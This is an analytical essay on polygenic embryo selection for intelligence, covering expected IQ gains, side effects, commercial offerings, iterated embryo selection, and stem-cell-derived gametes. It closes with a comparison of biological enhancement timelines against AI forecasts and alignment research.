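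Some healthy-looking embryos also fail to implant or end in miscarriage. When the highest-ranked embryo fails, the clinic transfers the next one, so the parents get the best of those that can survive. If each of five embryos has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, the average gain among couples who have a child falls from 5.5 points to about 3.1.

Ranking by a genetic score may also mean passing over the embryo that looks healthiest under the microscope. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (2026) compared selection by a breast cancer score with selection by the usual quality grades. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. The researchers advised against using such scores alone in routine care.

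Couples without European ancestry can expect a smaller gain. In the American sample, the correlation for Herasight's score was 66% as high among African American children as among children of European ancestry, and 59% as high among East Asian American children, although there were only 136 in that last group. The gain is proportional to the correlation, so 7.3 points would become about 4.8 and 4.3. These percentages come from comparisons between families, and nobody yet knows whether the correlation falls by as much among siblings.

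### Effects on other traits

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for intelligence will change other traits too. Gusev cites genetic correlations with IQ of 0.21 for autism, 0.06 for anorexia, and −0.25 for conscientiousness. Embryos with higher genetic scores for IQ therefore tend to carry a slightly higher genetic risk of autism and anorexia.

Educational attainment has a genetic correlation of 0.28 with bipolar disorder. Gusev estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment would multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4, raising a 1% risk to about 1.4%. Gusev did not publish the equivalent calculation for IQ.

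Herasight looked for side effects of selecting on its score by testing how the score was associated with 20 psychological traits in the American children. The associations were mostly favourable. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and did not show more autistic symptoms. But the researchers compared children from different families, so better homes could account for some of the favourable results.

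Parents could guard against side effects by ranking embryos on several traits at once, but the gain in each would be smaller. If they give equal weight to several unrelated traits, the gain in each is the single-trait gain divided by the square root of the number of traits. With four traits, a gain of 7.3 IQ points would shrink to about 3.7.

### From forecast to market

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection for intelligence to become feasible within five to ten years, or between 2019 and 2024. The first baby whose parents had used polygenic scores to choose an embryo was born in mid-2020. Live Science (2026) lists four companies that now sell this kind of selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Many countries still prohibit it. Karavani and colleagues found in a 2019 review that the United States did not regulate the choice of traits, while much of Europe allowed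 genetic testing of embryos only when there was a high risk of serious disease.

*What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional organisations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless. Companies can also present their figures in ways that make selection look more powerful than it is. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, it is twice the gain over an average embryo, which would be about 7 points. Gusev objects to such comparisons because parents who did without the test would choose at random and would rarely pick the lowest-scoring embryo. To produce a 7-point gain over a random choice, the score would need a direct correlation with IQ of about 0.44, almost the same as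 Herasight's corrected result.

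## Repeated selection as a route to superintelligence

With ten embryos, one round of selection adds perhaps 7 IQ points, and doubling that would take more than 500 embryos. Iterated embryo selection (IES) gets past this limit by making the chosen embryos the parents of the next batch. Bostrom gave it a prominent place in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how intellects far more capable than any human might come about. The procedure has four steps:

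1. Test the DNA of a batch of embryos and pick those with the highest genetic scores.
2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Fertilise the eggs with sperm from other chosen embryos to make a new batch.
4. Repeat until the gains have built up, then implant the final embryos.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2013) estimated in *In vitro eugenics* that each generation would take four to six months instead of decades, allowing 20 to 30 generations in ten years. He based this on estimates of the time for each step. Sperm take about 70 days to form in the body but might take only 35 in a laboratory. Eggs take about six months to mature in the body. A new embryo needs 7 days to reach the stage at which it yields stem cells, and those cells need at least another 28 days to multiply.

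Before Sparrow's paper, Shulman (2009) had described repeating the process for reproduction in *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?*, on the forecasting website The Uncertain Future, although Sparrow believed that nobody had explicitly discussed it. In an online discussion of Sparrow's paper, *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, one participant traced the same cycle to a 1998 diagram by the animal breeding researchers Haley and Visscher.

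### How large the gains could be

The simplest estimate multiplies the gain from one round, 11.5 points in the 2014 calculation, by the number of rounds. Bostrom's figures are somewhat higher:

| Selection | One-round gain multiplied | Bound in *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds of 1 in 10 | 57.5 | less than 65 |
| 10 rounds of 1 in 10 | 115 | less than 130 |
| Best version of every additive variant | – | more than 100, less than 300 |

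Bostrom presented gains of 65 and 130 IQ points as upper bounds and expected diminishing returns to keep the real gains below them. The bounds are loose, since even multiplying the gain from one round of selection by the number of rounds, with no diminishing returns, gives about 12% less.

All these figures assume that SNPs could predict half of the variance in IQ. With the direct heritability of 0.19 found since, multiplying the gain per round by the number of rounds gives about 36 points for five rounds and 71 for ten. With 0.3, roughly the value after correction for test error, the gains are 45 and 90 points. Starting from average donors, these larger gains would produce IQs of 145, which occurs in about one person in 740, and 190, which occurs in about one in a billion. On current evidence, then, five rounds would produce people as intelligent as many already alive, and ten would reach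 the extreme edge of the human range.

### Hsu's argument

Selection could produce people more intelligent than anyone alive without adding any new genes, because even the most intelligent people carry many variants that lower intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) suggested in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that roughly 10,000 moderately rare variants, most of them harmful, account for the normal variation in intelligence.

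Suppose there are 10,000 harmful variants, all with the same effect and each present on 5% of chromosomes. An average person then carries 1,000 harmful copies, and the standard deviation of that count is about 31. Someone with 969 copies is one standard deviation above average. Someone with none would be 32 standard deviations above average, but chance will never produce such a person.

According to the online discussion of Sparrow's paper, Hsu reached a similar figure from data, estimating that one standard deviation of IQ corresponds to 30 to 40 SNP differences and inferring that 30 to 40 standard deviations of improvement might be possible. Animal breeding offers a precedent. GeneSmith and kman, two pseudonymous writers who work on embryo editing, report in *How to Make Superbabies* that breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, the equivalent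 of a human 14 feet tall. Most of the change came from combining existing variants in one bird, and little from new mutations.

One participant in the discussion, apparently Shulman, gave four reasons not to expect repeated selection to add 600 IQ points. The figure of 40 standard deviations is the high end of a noisy estimate. Additive genetic differences have a standard deviation of about 10 IQ points, not 15, which reduces the total to 300–400. The effects may also stop adding up when many favourable variants are combined. Finally, farm animals were bred for traits such as extreme milk production that would have been a handicap in the wild, so easy gains were still available to breeders. Intelligence was useful to our ancestors, so more of the easy gains have probably already occurred through evolution.

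The last two objections are the serious ones, because they would apply even if Hsu's count of variants were right. Chicken breeding shows that a population can contain enough variation for enormous change in one trait, but also that other traits can suffer, since modern broiler chickens are not especially healthy. GeneSmith and kman attribute this to breeders who cared about health only as far as it affected productivity, and advise against pushing the first enhanced children much beyond natural human variation.

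### Variation and inbreeding

Selection reduces the genetic variation it depends on. A variant present on half of all chromosomes contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 units of variance, but once selection has raised its frequency to 90%, it contributes only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. But with thousands of variants, the frequency of each one changes slowly. In the example with 1,000 harmful copies, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would remove about 310 of them. The gain per round would fall from 11.5 points to about 9.8, for a total of 107 points instead of 115. The loss is modest even though the calculation assumes perfect knowledge of every variant's effect.

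It also assumes many donors. If the laboratory crosses only unrelated embryos, the number of donors behind each embryo doubles every round, from 2 after the first to 32 after the fifth and 1,024 after the tenth. A laboratory that started with one couple would have to cross siblings. By the fifth round, this inbreeding alone would halve the genetic variance among the embryos.

Inbreeding also exposes harmful recessive variants, which cause disease only in people who have two copies. If one donor carries a single copy and the laboratory crosses two of that donor's offspring, each embryo has a 1 in 16 chance of inheriting two copies. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom wrote that IES would need either a large supply of donors or a good deal of selection against such variants. Sparrow suggested bringing in new donors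 along the way and freezing embryos so researchers could cross them with later generations.

Using many donors solves the biological problem but leaves the child with no genetic parents in the usual sense, which creates a social problem. With 1,024 donors, each contributes on average 0.1% of the final embryo's DNA. Prospective parents could cross the final line with their own eggs or sperm, but that would roughly halve the child's expected advantage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a rough cost of $1 million to $100 million, which is too much to repeat for every couple. Bostrom argued that a laboratory would need to do it only once, because the resulting cell lines could supply very large numbers of embryos.

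### Whether the predictions would hold

Intelligence cannot be measured in an embryo, so a laboratory would have to run all ten rounds of selection using genetic effects estimated in the original population. A chicken breeder, by contrast, can weigh the birds in every generation and correct the predictions. Checking the predictions for intelligence even once, by testing children at about age ten, would add a decade.

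Some of the errors would come from the scores themselves. A SNP that only stands in for a nearby variant can become separated from it when eggs and sperm form. For variants a million DNA letters apart, this happens roughly 1% of the time per generation, so about 90% of the original association would remain after ten rounds (0.99¹⁰ = 0.90). Most useful SNPs are closer to the variants they stand in for and would lose less. Mixing donors of different ancestries could reduce accuracy more, since existing scores already predict less well outside the population in which researchers built them.

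A more basic doubt is whether the effects of variants add up. Among ordinary people, a rare helpful variant nearly always occurs as a single copy, so studies provide little evidence about the effect of two. Suppose the first copy adds 1 point and the second only 0.2. An additive score would predict a gain of 2 points for an embryo with two copies, but the actual gain would be 1.2. This problem is smaller if Hsu is right that most of the rare variants are harmful, because selection would then mostly favor the common versions, and most people already have two copies of those. But the effects of different genes could still overlap. Once selection has removed one fault from a biological pathway, removing a second from the same pathway may achieve nothing.

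An essay in The New Atlantis goes further and calls the scheme ridiculous, on the grounds that data from existing people cannot identify the genetic correlates of superhuman intelligence. That claim is too strong, because IES would not need variants that existing people lack. In the example above, the embryo with 690 harmful copies has an unusual combination of familiar variants. But the essay is right that nobody has data on how such combinations turn out.

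Its other warning is that some embryos yield stem cells more easily than others, so each round would also favour variants that help cells thrive in a dish. Some genes that are highly active in stem cells are also highly active in cancers, and researchers working only with embryos a few days old would not notice harm that appears in adults.

Side effects that are small in one round would also build up. Choosing the best of ten embryos moves the genetic score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so ten rounds would move it by about 11. Sasha Gusev cites a genetic correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism. At that correlation, ten rounds would raise the genetic liability to autism by about 2.3 standard deviations unless the laboratory selected against it. Bostrom pointed out that IES provides enough selection to improve several traits at once, but this helps only with traits that researchers have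 thought to measure.

Even if repeated selection worked, the predicted IQ would lose its usual meaning, because IQ describes a person's position among other people. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score 200, and only about 8 billion people are alive, so test makers have nobody to calibrate such a score against. A predicted IQ of 200 is a sum of estimated genetic effects, and nobody knows what a person with that genome could do.

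### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

IES cannot begin until researchers can make working human eggs and sperm from stem cells, a process called in vitro gametogenesis. They have made both in mice and used them to produce offspring. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. According to Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), the pups from these eggs lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups of their own.

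Conception, a company that collaborates with Hayashi, announced in June 2026 that it had made immature human eggs, called primary oocytes. Its researchers turned blood cells into stem cells and grew these into miniature ovaries containing the oocytes. A primary oocyte has started but not finished meiosis, the cell division that leaves an egg with one copy of each chromosome instead of the two found in most cells. Conception still has to grow its eggs to maturity.

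Research on sperm has reached a similar point. A team led by Kotaro Sasaki at the University of Pennsylvania reprogrammed human skin or blood cells, combined them with supporting cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted the result into live mice (Penn Today, *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution*, 2026). EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that the human cells became spermatogonia, the cells from which sperm develop. Some of the transplanted cells began meiosis, but none matured fully. There have also been claims of complete human sperm production in the laboratory. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) discusses the remaining scientific and safety problems.

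Laboratories can already derive stem cells from human embryos, which is one part of the IES cycle. To complete a single round, they would also need to produce mature eggs and sperm from those cells and show that the two together produce normal embryos. Ten rounds would be harder. Sparrow's main concern was epigenetic errors, which are faults in the chemical marks that control which genes are active. An error too small to matter in one generation could build up over many. The body resets most of these marks when it forms eggs and sperm, so each round might correct the errors of the last, but the resetting can also go wrong. If each round had a 5% chance of introducing a serious undetected fault, about 40% of the lines would have at least one after ten rounds.

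The law is another obstacle. Researchers would have to create embryos they did not intend to implant, which a number of countries prohibit. Sparrow expected these bans to weaken, because infertile people would want the same technology and nobody could test its safety without making embryos.

Past forecasts have been too optimistic. In 2008 the Hinxton Group, an international group of stem cell scientists and ethicists, predicted that scientists would make human eggs and sperm from stem cells within ten years. Hayashi estimated in 2013 that human use might be 10 or even 50 years away, which may still prove right.

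### Why Bostrom expected machines to go further

Bostrom concluded that biological enhancement could probably achieve at least weak forms of superintelligence. The average person produced by iterated embryo selection might equal or somewhat exceed the most intelligent human who has ever lived. A large population of such people, with suitable education and institutions, might form a collective superintelligence, a group that far outperforms any existing one even if no single member does.

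Bostrom thought machines could ultimately become much more intelligent than biological brains. Transistors operate about ten million times faster than neurons. A brain also has to fit inside a skull that can pass through the birth canal, while a computer can be as large as its owners can afford. Bostrom therefore thought that true superintelligence would plausibly come first from AI, although he was unsure how long that would take. He saw the two routes as connected because enhanced researchers might be able to build such machines if present-day researchers could not.

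The biological route would also be slow. Bostrom allowed five to ten years to gather the genetic data, ten years for many parents to take up selection, and 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up and start productive work. That adds up to 35 to 45 years from 2014, so he expected little effect on society before the middle of the century. IES would take longer if scientists were slow to develop a way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The first child chosen with a polygenic score, born in mid-2020, will turn 20 in 2040.

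### The delay and current AI forecasts

If every missing part of IES became available at the end of 2026, the first people produced by ten rounds of it would reach the ages Bostrom assumed between about 2051 and 2058. The ten rounds would take three to five years at Sparrow's pace, and pregnancy another nine months.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. Even if these dates are 20 years too early, AI would still reach superintelligence before repeated selection could. Faster progress in biology would speed up selection only a little, because most of the delay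 is the time children take to grow up.

Some people, including GeneSmith, kman and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, still want enhanced humans, but to help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* surveys techniques that seem plausibly feasible within two decades. Bostrom argued in 2014 that greater human intelligence would speed up work on safety more than work on AI itself. He expected controlling a superintelligence to depend more on foresight and reasoning than building one does, because trial and error is of limited use when the first failure could be catastrophic.

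GeneSmith and kman are more hopeful about gene editing than selection. They calculate that 500 edits could add about 50 IQ points, compared with 12 for choosing the best of 500 embryos. Editing would avoid the many rounds of IES, but an edited child would still need two decades to become a researcher. If the methods in Benson-Tilsen's survey took the full 20 years to develop, the first children born using them would begin work in the 2060s. They could help with alignment only if AI development slowed by decades, or if much of the problem remained unsolved long after powerful AI had arrived.

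The same question came up in 2014 in *SRG 4*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One participant suggested studying how efficiently money could speed up techniques such as IES, but thought work on AI risk had too little funding to spare any. Another replied that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas.
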